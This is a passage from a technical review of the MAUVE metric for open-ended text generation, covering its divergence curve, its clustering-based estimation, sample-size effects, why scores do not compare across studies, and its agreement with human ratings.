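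Djolonga and colleagues proved the match with precision and recall for distributions over a finite list of categories, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extended it to general distributions. Researchers are still working on how to estimate the full curves from samples. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on classifiers.

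MAUVE reports only the area under the divergence curve, so its score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, even though that distinction motivated the work. Swapping P and Q reflects the curve across the diagonal of the square and leaves the area unchanged. Systems A and B have mirror-image curves, so both score 0.28, although one writes only sensible stories and the other writes nonsense half the time. A developer who wants to know which problem to fix has to look at the curve, which the MAUVE software also returns.

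### What the constant c changes

Pillutla and colleagues chose c = 5 because it spreads the scores out, giving readable values for both good and bad systems. With c = 1, the lowest possible score would be 0.5, and system C would score 0.97 instead of 0.67.

Both MAUVE papers say that c changes the scores but not the order of the systems, because exp(−cx) falls as x rises. This argument is valid when one curve lies entirely above the other. Changing c moves each point (u, v) to (uᵏ, vᵏ) for some positive k, so the higher curve stays higher everywhere and the area under it stays larger.

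The argument fails when two curves cross. Each curve then encloses some area that the other doesn't, and changing c shrinks some regions of the square more than others. Suppose 80% of human stories in some genre end happily and 20% end sadly. System D writes 15% happy endings and 85% sad ones. System E has the right proportions but writes nonsense half the time.

| | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
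| System D (wrong proportions) | 0.898 | 0.265 |
| System E (half nonsense) | 0.893 | 0.277 |

System D scores higher with c = 1, and system E scores higher with c = 5. As c grows, the score depends more on the part of the curve around λ = ½, where system E has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.216 against 0.230).

Such reversals happen only between systems with similar scores, but developers often compare such systems. For the smallest Grover model, Pillutla and colleagues plot crossing curves for nucleus and ancestral sampling. Nucleus sampling has a slightly smaller Type I error and a larger Type II error. In their results, ancestral sampling scores 0.700 and nucleus sampling, at p = 0.96, scores 0.701. A gap that small could also be due to chance, but even with exact scores the order would depend on c. Using c = 5 everywhere makes scores comparable across studies, but that ranking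 is still arbitrary.

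## From texts to a score: embedding, clustering and sample size

The divergence curve requires the probability of each category of text, both for people and for the system, but real writing has no agreed list of categories. Practically all long texts in a sample are unique, so if every distinct text were its own category, the human and machine samples would have nothing in common and every system would score the minimum, 1/252. MAUVE therefore groups similar texts into clusters and compares how many human and machine texts fall into each one.

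### The procedure

Pillutla and colleagues compute the score in six steps. The numbers below come from their experiment on web text.

1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts. The machine receives the first 35 tokens of each human text and continues it, up to a total of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.
2. Feed each text to GPT-2 Large and keep the *hidden state* at the last token. This is the list of 1,280 numbers from which the model would predict the next token. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so only the state at the last token can reflect the whole text.
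3. Shorten these embeddings with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. Keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance, and rescale every embedding to length 1.
4. Pool all 10,000 embeddings and divide them into 500 clusters with the *k-means* algorithm. K-means starts with 500 centers, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its texts, and repeats until the clusters settle. Run it five times and keep the tightest clustering.
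5. Count the texts in each cluster. If a cluster holds 12 of the 5,000 human texts and 8 of the 5,000 machine texts, its estimated probability is 0.0024 for people and 0.0016 for the system.
6. Use the two lists of 500 probabilities as P and Q in the formulas for the divergence curve, with c = 5 and a grid of values for λ, and calculate the area.

Each step loses information. A sample of 5,000 texts will probably miss any given kind of text that people write one time in 50,000, and the length limit cuts off the ends of longer texts. The last hidden state reflects the end of a text better than its beginning, so some errors don't affect the score. PCA drops the directions with the least variation, even if they capture something readers care about.

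The k-means step discards the most information because it keeps only each text's cluster number. Two texts in the same cluster count as identical, and a machine text in a cluster next to the human texts counts as just as wrong as one in a distant cluster.

K-means has to cluster the human and machine texts together, because clusters found separately would not correspond to each other. The clusters therefore depend on the machine texts, and when a developer scores two systems against the same 5,000 human texts, each system gets its own clusters and its own list of human probabilities. K-means also starts from random centers, so the score changes a little from run to run.

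The choice of clustering method seems to have little effect on how MAUVE ranks systems. Pillutla and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000, and the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 with the ranking from 500 clusters. Two other ways of dividing the embeddings, a neural mixture model with 1,000 clusters and a regular grid with 744 cells, gave correlations of at least 0.99. But the systems in that study differed widely. GPT-2 XL scored 0.02 with greedy decoding and 0.94 with nucleus sampling, and almost any sensible clustering would put those two in the right order.

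### What happens inside a cluster

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, split the KL divergence between two text distributions into a part that clusters capture and a part that they miss. Every text x belongs to exactly one cluster c. Its probability is therefore the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within the cluster, P(x) = P(c) × P(x|c), and likewise for Q. Taking logarithms gives

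log [P(x) / Q(x)] = log [P(c) / Q(c)] + log [P(x|c) / Q(x|c)]

and averaging over human texts gives

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)] + Σ P(c) KL(P(·|c) ‖ Q(·|c))

Both sums run over the clusters. The first is the KL divergence between the two lists of cluster probabilities. The second is the average divergence within clusters, which MAUVE omits.

Suppose there are only four stories, two with happy endings and two with sad ones, and each pair forms a cluster.

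| Source | Happy story 1 | Happy story 2 | Sad story 1 | Sad story 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| System F | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When System F writes a happy ending, it tells the same story nine times out of ten. Its KL(P‖Q) is 0.26, all of it within the happy cluster. Both sources write happy endings half the time, so the divergence between clusters is zero and MAUVE is 1. A system that memorized 500 texts, one from each cluster, and produced them in the same proportions as human writers would also score 1 if the clusters stayed fixed. In practice, k-means would form new clusters around the copies, so a developer couldn't aim for exactly this result.

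A KL divergence is never negative, so the divergence between clusters can't exceed the divergence between whole texts. This also holds when the mixture R replaces Q. With exact probabilities, clustering can therefore raise a MAUVE score but not lower it.

Clustering greatly raises the score for long texts. Nucleus sampling gives nearly every long human text a probability of zero, so P and Q hardly overlap and the exact score is 0.004, the minimum. On clusters, GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling scores 0.94. The exact score measures whether a system can write the same texts as people. The score on clusters measures whether it writes similar kinds of text in similar proportions, which is more useful to know for open-ended generation.

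### "Right for the wrong reasons"

Pimentel and colleagues tested how the two quantities relate in practice. They had four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling, continue the first 10 words of 5,000 web texts. For each size, they compared the true probability of the generated texts with two estimates. The first came from a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, fitted to the sampled texts. The second was the probability of the text's cluster.

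The 5-gram estimates correlated strongly with the true probabilities, although the models had seen very little data. The cluster probabilities correlated negatively with the true probabilities for all four sizes. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that MAUVE poorly estimates the divergence it was designed to approximate.

Text length probably accounts for part of this contrast. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so a 5-gram model and GPT-2 will both assign lower probabilities to long texts than to short ones, whereas the size of a text's cluster need not depend on its length. A divergence also depends on the ratio of P to Q, and the test examined only Q. The decomposition is stronger evidence because it holds for any clusters and any texts.

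Pimentel and colleagues then compared several divergences with the human ratings that Pillutla and colleagues had collected. They tried KL divergence in both directions, an exponentiated version that behaves like perplexity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and MAUVE's area. All of them agreed better with the ratings, and varied less between random seeds, when computed on clusters instead of whole texts. KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area.

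To find out what the clusters respond to, they compared 2,500 human web texts with 2,500 others that they had altered.

| Change to the second set of human texts | Effect on the divergences computed on clusters |
|---|---|
| Remove every "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cut each text to a third of its length | Larger than removing the articles |
| Swap the first halves of different texts | Clear increase |
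| Remove all common function words, such as "that" and "so" | Very large increase |
| Shuffle the words within each text | Very large increase |

All the divergences ranked these changes in the same order. They also scored the human texts without articles as closer to normal human writing than GPT-2 XL's output. A reader would notice missing articles in the first sentence, but a developer could not rely on MAUVE to detect this kind of error. Strong models rarely make such errors, however, and Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring surface features may even help when all the systems write grammatically.

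Clusters also capture some properties of a text much better than others. Pimentel and colleagues labeled each cluster with the most common category among its texts and used the labels to classify new texts. Clusters formed from ordinary web text separated positive from negative reviews, provided there were many clusters. Clusters reliably identified the author of a news article or the topic of a post only when they were formed from the same collection as those texts. A text's cluster was also a poor predictor of its share of punctuation or function words, explaining at most about 20% of the variation.

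Pimentel and colleagues concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons", which is fair as far as the divergence curve is concerned. Pillutla and colleagues motivated the metric with the trade-off between Type I and Type II errors, but older divergences do just as well when computed on clusters. Pillutla and colleagues found much the same in 2023, when they tried other divergences from the same family as KL and all the resulting scores correlated perfectly. The mixture R isn't essential for avoiding infinite values either, since Pimentel and colleagues avoided them by adding 1 to the count of every cluster.

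The experiments are weaker evidence that divergences between whole texts are worse measures of quality. Nobody can compute those divergences exactly, so the comparison estimated them with small models fitted to a few thousand texts. It shows only that clustering works better than the estimates that are feasible with so little data. Eight versions of GPT-2 are also too few to distinguish the divergences from one another, and the small lead over MAUVE's area could be chance.

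### Why two samples of human text do not score 1

MAUVE is 1 when P and Q are equal, but it is estimated from cluster counts in samples, and these counts differ by chance even if both samples come from the same source. A cluster that holds 0.2% of human writing might contain 12 texts from one sample of 5,000 and 8 from another, and this chance difference affects the score just as a real one would.

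The size of the effect is possible to estimate. When two distributions are close, KL(P‖R) is approximately ½ Σ (P − R)²/R, and P − R equals (1 − λ)(P − Q). For two samples of n texts from the same source, sorted into k clusters, the expected value of Σ (P − Q)²/R is about 2(k − 1)/n. Therefore

KL(P‖R) ≈ (1 − λ)² (k − 1)/n and KL(Q‖R) ≈ λ² (k − 1)/n

With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per side, (k − 1)/n is about 0.1. At λ = ½ both divergences are about 0.025, so the point on the curve is (0.88, 0.88) instead of (1, 1). The area under the curve is about 0.97. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

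| Texts per side | Score of human against human text, 500 clusters | Same, with one cluster for every ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival distance in *SOL*, scored two separate sets of 5,000 human web texts against each other and got 0.970, which agrees with the estimate.

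With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts, a system that wrote exactly like people would be expected to score about 0.97, so GPT-2 XL's 0.94 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The maximum may have been a little higher in that experiment, because the machine texts continued the openings of the human texts, and so the two sets matched in subject more closely than two independent samples would.

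### How the number of texts and clusters changes the score

More texts in each cluster reduce the chance differences, which raises the score, while more clusters tend to lower it. By the decomposition of KL divergence, splitting a cluster in two can increase the measured divergence but not reduce it, because a difference hidden within the old cluster can then appear between the new ones. This is only a tendency because k-means doesn't simply split the old clusters when a developer increases their number.

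Pillutla and colleagues warned in 2021 that using too few clusters makes the distributions look closer than they are, while using too many leaves most clusters nearly empty and makes all systems look equally far from human text.

A common choice is one cluster for every ten texts. This keeps the chance differences constant, as the last column of the table shows, but the clusters become finer as the sample grows, so a system whose texts differ from human texts should score lower. Kornhardt and colleagues varied the numbers of texts and clusters for a single diffusion model on news sentences and found that, with one cluster per ten texts, the score had not stabilized at 5,000 texts per side.

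Franca and Tong found the same direction of change when they scored many models with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 texts per side. Every model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024. On web text, the gap between the best and worst trained models was 0.36 with 128 texts and 0.62 with 1,024, so small samples also make models look more alike.

The order of the models also changed with sample size. Rankings from 128 and 1,024 web texts had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, and a diffusion model called Duo fell from fourth place to eighth. On news sentences, rankings from different sample sizes correlated at 0.98 or more. Pillutla and colleagues' 2021 finding that rankings hardly depend on the number of clusters is compatible with this, because they kept the sample at 5,000 texts and compared systems that were further apart.

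### What the theory says about the error

The 2023 paper by Pillutla and colleagues gives an upper bound on the estimation error. It applies to the frontier integral, which is 0 for identical distributions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected error is at most

√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The first two terms come from estimating k probabilities from n texts and shrink as the sample grows. The third comes from replacing texts with clusters and shrinks as the number of clusters grows. If every hidden constant were 1, the bound for 5,000 texts would be smallest at about 25 clusters, where it would be 0.12, compared with 0.42 at the usual 500 clusters.

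This is a poor guide to the best number of clusters, because the constants are unlikely to be 1 and a bound describes the worst case. By the estimate above, two samples of human text would have a frontier integral of about 0.03 with 500 clusters, far below 0.42. The 1/k term also assumes the best possible division of texts into k groups. K-means groups texts by similarity and doesn't guarantee the best division, and Pimentel and colleagues note that its error may be large. The bound is more useful for showing what happens as the sample grows. With one cluster for every ten texts, the first two terms never shrink, however many texts a developer collects.

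Pillutla and colleagues also proved a bound for *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to every cluster's count before the counts become probabilities. Kornhardt and colleagues describe a version called MAUVE\*, which adds 0.5 to each count. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, an empty cluster gets a probability of 0.5/5,250, or about 0.0001, instead of zero. Smoothing helps most when there are many clusters with few texts in each.

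Clustering is not the only way to estimate the divergence curve. The 2023 paper tested three alternatives:

- Looking at which texts lie nearest to each text, and using the mix of human and machine neighbors to estimate the ratio of P to Q.
- Training a classifier to tell human from machine texts and deriving the same ratio from its predictions.
- Treating each set of embeddings as a multivariate normal distribution.

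All three alternatives to clustering detected the expected differences in quality and correlated with human ratings. The first two were somewhat worse than clustering at identifying good settings for a system, and the third worked only after an extreme reduction in the number of dimensions. Pillutla and colleagues therefore recommend clustering as the default.

### Why scores from different studies are not comparable

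The diffusion model MDLM is a useful test case because several research groups have evaluated it. The table shows two evaluations by Franca and Tong, and the perplexity that Kornhardt and colleagues found for their own MDLM samples.

| MDLM samples | Text length | Texts per side | Sampling steps | Generation perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca and Tong, web text | 1,024 tokens, of which MAUVE used 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 110.5 | 0.827 |
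| Franca and Tong, news sentences | 128 tokens | 1,024 | 1,024 | 108.8 | 0.692 |
| Kornhardt and colleagues, web text | 1,024 tokens | 5,000 | 1,000 | 59.4 | – |

The two MAUVE scores differ by 0.135, even though they come from one study with the same sample size and software version. They are for versions of MDLM trained on different collections, and for texts of very different lengths. Another diffusion model, LangFlow, scored 0.818 on web text and 0.009 on news sentences. A developer who saw only the first score could conclude that LangFlow is about as good as MDLM, while one who saw only the second could conclude that it is very poor.

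As the perplexities show, even "MDLM on web text" can refer to different systems. Both groups used GPT-2 Large as the scoring model and about 1,000 sampling steps, yet one perplexity is almost twice the other. The most likely cause is the sampler. MDLM's released sampler draws random numbers with 32-bit precision, and Kornhardt and colleagues compare it with a sampler that draws from the exact probabilities. As Amin and colleagues found, low-precision random numbers make rare tokens less frequent. Such a change in the texts would affect the MAUVE score, but we can't tell by how much from the perplexities alone.

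Some causes of differences between MAUVE scores are well established, because researchers changed one thing and kept the rest constant.

| What changes | Effect on MAUVE | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer texts per side | Higher score | Franca and Tong, for every trained model they tested |
| More clusters for the same texts | Lower score | The decomposition of KL divergence, and the chance differences between samples |
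| Longer machine texts | Lower score | Pillutla and colleagues, for all sizes of GPT-2 |
| Stray formatting markers in the texts | Lower score | Kornhardt and colleagues, for human text |

Kornhardt and colleagues demonstrated the last effect by inserting markers into otherwise unchanged human web texts. They used the marker that the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google language model, places at the start of a text. The score was 0.970 without markers, 0.937 when the number of markers was 1% of the number of words, 0.789 at 5% and 0.656 at 10%. Such leftovers occur in practice because models trained on the news sentences often use BERT's tokenizer, so Kornhardt and colleagues gave their human news texts the same markers as the generated ones. A mismatch of this kind could explain a score as low as LangFlow's 0.009, though that is a guess.

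Studies also differ in the text they feed to the embedding model. Pillutla and colleagues define a sample as the prompt together with its continuation. Kornhardt and colleagues cut the 35-token prompt from both the human and the machine texts in their comparison with human ratings. Leaving the prompts in makes the two sets more alike, because their first 35 tokens are identical. Pimentel and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the embedding model, cut all texts to 512 tokens and smoothed the counts, so their values would differ from the 2021 scores even for the same texts.

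Anyone reporting a MAUVE score therefore needs to describe the whole calculation. Franca and Tong's benchmark is a good example. They give the software version, the embedding model, the number of tokens it processes, the number of texts per side and the k-means settings, and they average the score over five random subsets. For each set of generated texts, they also record the exact model weights and code. They advise researchers to state the sampler's numerical precision and to compare MAUVE scores only when the sample sizes are identical.

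It would also help readers to see the score of human text against other human text under the same settings, which shows how high a perfect system could be expected to score. They also need the standard deviation over repeated runs with new samples, because without it a gap of 0.01 between two systems is hard to interpret. Researchers who want to compare a new system with an old one should score both again, with the same human texts and settings, instead of copying the old score from its paper. This is easy when the old system's developers have published its generated texts. Otherwise the researchers have to generate new ones with the same sampler.

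## Does MAUVE agree with human readers?

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues tested whether MAUVE's scores moved in the expected direction when they changed a system, then compared the scores with ratings by human readers. Both tests gave good results, and researchers still cite them as the main evidence for the metric. But the human ratings cover only GPT-2, and two groups that reused them in 2026 reached very different conclusions.

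### Tests with an expected answer

GPT-2 tends to drift off topic and lose coherence as it writes more, so a good metric should give lower scores to longer texts. Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE fell steadily as they raised the maximum length, for every size of GPT-2. The Fréchet distance, borrowed from image generation, instead gave better scores to longer texts, and generation perplexity moved up and down for some model sizes.

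They also compared decoding algorithms on GPT-2 XL, including an adversarial sampler that they built to game generation perplexity. It draws the first 15% of a text at random from the whole vocabulary, then picks each later token to keep the text's perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing. The table's perplexity column shows the distance from the perplexity of human text, so lower is better. The readers' score is a Bradley–Terry strength on the paper's scale.

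| Decoding algorithm | MAUVE | Distance from human perplexity | Readers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial sampler | 0.06 | 0.05 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 0.02 | 11.3 | – |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.88 | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 1.5 | 15.7 |

MAUVE ranked the decoding methods in the expected order, with nucleus sampling highest and greedy decoding far below ancestral sampling. Generation perplexity ranked the adversarial sampler first and greedy decoding above ancestral sampling.

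With nucleus sampling, MAUVE also rose with the size of the model, as did the readers' scores:

| GPT-2 size | MAUVE | Distance from human perplexity | Readers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.878 | 11.2 | −15.9 |
| Medium | 0.915 | 8.5 | −3.4 |
| Large | 0.936 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| XL | 0.940 | 1.5 | 15.7 |

Many metrics could pass a test like this, since larger models are better in most respects. Ancestral sampling was a harder test because readers unexpectedly preferred the small model to the medium one. Of the automatic metrics in the study, only MAUVE ranked the two models in the same order as the readers.

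MAUVE's ranking of the decoding algorithms depends on the task. Kornhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 XL on texts of up to 256 tokens. When the model continued the first 35 tokens of a web page, greedy decoding scored 0.070, ancestral sampling 0.941 and nucleus sampling 0.961. When it wrote without a prompt, ancestral sampling scored 0.883 and nucleus sampling 0.874. That gap is about as large as the standard deviation of either score, so it is weak evidence of a reversal, but nucleus sampling no longer had a clear lead. The human ratings from 2021 cover only continuations of a prompt.

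### The 2021 human study

Pillutla and colleagues collected ratings for nine sources of text. Eight combined one of the four sizes of GPT-2 with either ancestral or nucleus sampling, and the ninth was the human continuation of the same prompt. In each round, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a prompt and two continuations, then marked on a five-point scale which was more human-like, which was more interesting and which made more sense. In all, 214 workers gave 3,240 ratings, or 90 for each of the 36 pairs of sources.

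The workers read texts of at most 256 tokens, because people find longer ones hard to judge. MAUVE scored texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the workers never saw most of the text it scored in long samples.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the readers' ranking of the eight machine settings. The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones.

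| Question | MAUVE | Generation perplexity | Zipf coefficient | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human-like | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.595 |
| More interesting | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.524 | 0.405 |
| More sensible | 0.857 | 0.738 | 0.690 | 0.524 |

MAUVE had the highest correlation on all three questions. Its correlation was strongest for human-likeness, which is closest to what it measures, and weakest for interest, which a text can lack while still resembling ordinary human writing.

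For eight systems, a correlation of 0.952 means that the two rankings are nearly identical. They could differ, for example, only in the order of two separate pairs of neighbors. Only 23 of the 40,320 possible orderings agree at least this closely, so a random ranking would do so about once in 1,750 tries. MAUVE's scores clearly reflected something that readers noticed.

MAUVE's lead over the other metrics is less certain. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.99 for MAUVE's correlation on human-likeness, and 0.22 to 0.97 for that of generation perplexity. Almost all of MAUVE's interval lies inside the other, so these data, which cover only eight systems, don't clearly separate the two metrics. The comparison is rough because both metrics ranked the same systems.

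Some of the ratings were also careless. The analysis code that Pillutla and colleagues released discards every response that took 25 seconds or less. Kornhardt and colleagues applied the same rule and kept only 1,698 of the 3,240 ratings. A prompt and two continuations total about 350 words, which most people need more than a minute to read, so the workers who gave the discarded ratings can't have read everything. That leaves an average of 47 ratings per pair. With so few ratings, the share of readers who choose one system will typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points even if readers have no preference.

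Pillutla and colleagues collected no human ratings for news or stories. Instead, they trained a classifier to distinguish human from machine text and measured how well each metric correlated with the classifier's accuracy. MAUVE's correlation was 0.956 for news and 0.893 for stories, where Self-BLEU came close at 0.857. These results are useful evidence that MAUVE detects differences between human and machine text, but weak evidence that it agrees with human readers, because a classifier can rely on features that people don't notice or care about.

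### Two recalculations from the same ratings

Kornhardt and colleagues compared MAUVE with the 2021 ratings to test their metric, SOL, which compares two collections through the embeddings of all their tokens. They couldn't use the original machine texts because the public archive contained samples from only two of the four model sizes, with prompts of 10 tokens instead of 35. They therefore generated 5,000 new continuations with each of the eight settings, repeating this five times with different random seeds.

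They report a *worst-case correlation*, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper. It is the lowest correlation with the readers' ranking across every combination of shifting each system's average score over the five seeds up or down by one standard deviation. A worst-case value below the 2021 figure therefore doesn't show that MAUVE has become less accurate.

Liu and colleagues made the same comparison for their metric, CHORD, which uses embeddings from a prompt about coherence. They scored the exact texts the workers had read, recovering them from the ratings file. The table shows all the MAUVE results. The embeddings come from GPT-2 Large unless the table names another model.

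| Calculation | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillutla and colleagues, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Kornhardt and colleagues, up to 1,024 tokens, worst case | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Kornhardt and colleagues, up to 256 tokens, worst case | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.833 |
| Liu and colleagues, 256 tokens | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, 256 tokens, ELECTRA embeddings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

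In Liu and colleagues' calculation, standard MAUVE had no relationship with the readers' preferences. With eight systems, the correlation of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.38, so −0.21 is indistinguishable from zero, and the negative values don't mean that MAUVE preferred worse systems. With embeddings from ELECTRA, another Google language model similar in purpose to BERT, MAUVE agreed with the readers about as well as in 2021.

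### Does text length explain the gap?

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the short texts. MAUVE's scores for the eight settings lay in a narrow range, and the team had found in a separate experiment that the metric is sensitive to length. In that experiment, they cut texts from several sources, including the diffusion models SEDD and ELF-L, to different lengths and scored 500 at a time against 500 human texts.

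| Source | 128 tokens | 256 | 384 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human text | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SEDD | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ELF-L | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Length clearly matters when the systems are of different kinds. ELF-L is ahead of GPT-2 Large at 384 tokens and far behind it at 512. GPT-2 Large itself rises from 0.58 to 0.83 between those lengths, which doesn't fit the steady decline of 2021. (Most texts in this experiment had only about 500 tokens, so the last two columns mostly score the same texts. ELF-L's were longer, at about 930 tokens.)

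But length can't explain the failure on the 2021 ratings, because Kornhardt and colleagues also scored texts of at most 256 tokens. MAUVE's worst-case correlation with human-likeness was 0.881 at that length and 0.857 at 1,024 tokens. At the shorter length, the correlation was also higher for sensibleness but lower for interest, and none of the three differences was larger than 0.071. The two groups' results for human-likeness at 256 tokens differ by about 1.1. All eight settings are versions of GPT-2, so a change in length probably affects them similarly and leaves their order mostly unchanged.

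The calculations differ in several other respects:

| | Kornhardt and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | Newly generated | The ones that workers read |
| Texts per system | 5,000 for each of five seeds | 578 to 606 |
| Prompt | Removed before scoring | Included in the scored text |
| Human texts for comparison | Continuations of the same prompts | Other web pages, from OpenWebText |
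| Ratings | 1,698, after removing fast responses | 3,240 |

The small number of texts is one likely cause. Liu and colleagues used one cluster for every ten texts. At that ratio, the chance variation in a score shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of texts, so it would be about three times as large with 600 texts as with 5,000. In 2021, the scores of GPT-2 Large and XL with nucleus sampling differed by only 0.004, so variation that is negligible in a large sample could change the ranking of such similar systems in a small one.

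The choice of human texts may also matter. The 2021 study used shared prompts, so its human and machine texts covered similar subjects. If the human texts that Liu and colleagues used came from other web pages, all eight systems would differ from them in subject as well as quality. That would lower all the scores and could hide differences in quality, which fits the narrow range they observed.

Neither cause is sufficient alone, because ELECTRA's embeddings gave good results with the same 600 texts and human pages, so the sample contained enough information to rank the systems. In 2021, the choice of embedding model hardly mattered. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Large with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.993. But that comparison included greedy decoding, which any embedding model would place near the bottom.

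GPT-2 embeddings most plausibly rank similar systems correctly when the sample is large and the human texts match in subject, and become unreliable when the sample is small or the subjects differ. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to score the judged machine texts against the judged human continuations, which are part of the same ratings. If the correlation stayed near zero, the small sample would be the most likely cause, and if it recovered, the mismatched web pages would be.

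In either case, the correlation of 0.952 comes from 5,000 texts per system, and it may not hold for a developer who checks only 500.

### How much eight versions of GPT-2 can establish

The eight settings are poorly suited to telling good metrics from mediocre ones. They differ only in model size and one decoding choice, and a larger GPT-2 repeats itself less, stays on topic longer, and uses words in more natural proportions. A metric that captures any one of these properties will rank the settings much as readers do.

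Liu and colleagues' results show how easy the test is. Seven of the eight metrics they compared had correlations between 0.81 and 0.98 with human-likeness. The lowest of these, at 0.81, was the entropy of word frequencies, scored by how close it came to the value for human text. That measure ignores word order, so shuffling the words in every text wouldn't change its score. The Zipf coefficient, which also ignores word order, reached 0.833 in 2021. A metric can therefore reach a correlation of 0.8 on this test even if it can't distinguish sentences from the same words in random order.

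Including more systems would give a more precise estimate of the correlation. With 30 systems, a correlation of 0.81 would have a confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.91, compared with 0.22 to 0.97 for eight. But 30 systems form 435 pairs, and at 90 ratings per pair and 40 cents per rating, a full study would cost $15,660 for one kind of text. Researchers could spend less by rating only some of the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model can estimate every system's strength as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. The systems should also come from different families, since 30 versions of GPT-2 would have the same weakness as the original eight.

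### Where MAUVE and readers disagree

MAUVE's disagreements with human readers become clearer when the systems differ in more than size. Liu and colleagues ran a small blind study of two GPT-2 models and four diffusion models, all writing without a prompt. Two annotators read 60 pairs, each with a human text and a machine text of 120 to 190 tokens, and chose the better and more coherent text or declared a tie. They agreed on 49 pairs. The table compares their choices with MAUVE scores for the same systems, computed on samples of 500 texts of 512 tokens.

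| System | MAUVE | Human text preferred | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD (diffusion) | 0.89 | 80% | 15% |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 0.87 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 50% | 35% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 45% | 30% |
| LangFlow (diffusion) | 0.65 | 95% | 0% |
| ELF-L (diffusion) | 0.09 | 80% | 20% |

MDLM has the second-highest MAUVE score, but its texts lost every comparison. Each row has only ten pairs, so the order within the diffusion models is unreliable. The difference between GPT-2 and the diffusion models is better supported. Human text led GPT-2 by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −20 to 47.5) and the diffusion models by 80 points (63.7 to 93.8).

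The annotators judged one text at a time, while MAUVE also rewards variety across a collection. GPT-2 with nucleus sampling might write better texts on a narrower range of subjects, which could account for part of the disagreement. But that doesn't justify the high scores of SEDD and MDLM. One SEDD sample includes the line "She's popular and she's popular" about the writer's daughter. People rarely write like that, so a measure of resemblance to human text should penalize it too.

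MAUVE errs in the opposite direction on ELF-L. The model's score of 0.09 suggests nearly worthless output, although the annotators liked its output no less than that of the other diffusion models. ELF-L scored 0.73 at 384 tokens, so the cutoff seems to have affected the score more than the quality of the writing did.

MAUVE scores and human preferences also differed in a comparison of two decoding algorithms. *Contrastive decoding* favors tokens that get a much higher probability from a large language model than from a small one. *Contrastive search* chooses among a model's most probable tokens and penalizes those that are too similar to the text so far. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding For Open-ended Text Generation* (Su and Xu, 2022), contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score, but human annotators preferred contrastive search by substantial margins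 in all three kinds of text tested. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences.

Their result is a direct counterexample to using MAUVE as a stand-in for readers, but it is weaker evidence that MAUVE fails at comparing distributions. Annotators who compare two texts can't see whether a decoding algorithm treats many prompts alike, and they may prefer a text that is tidier than what people usually write. Readers can therefore prefer a system whose outputs, taken together, are further from the human distribution. The comparison also involves only two algorithms, so it can't show how often readers and MAUVE rank systems in opposite orders.

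More recent decoding studies use newer models but have the same limit. Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, proposed a decoding algorithm that adjusts its settings to the model's uncertainty. They tested it on six open models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and calculated MAUVE along with other automatic metrics. Four native English speakers also compared 600 pairs of continuations, 200 from each of three datasets, for coherence and fluency.

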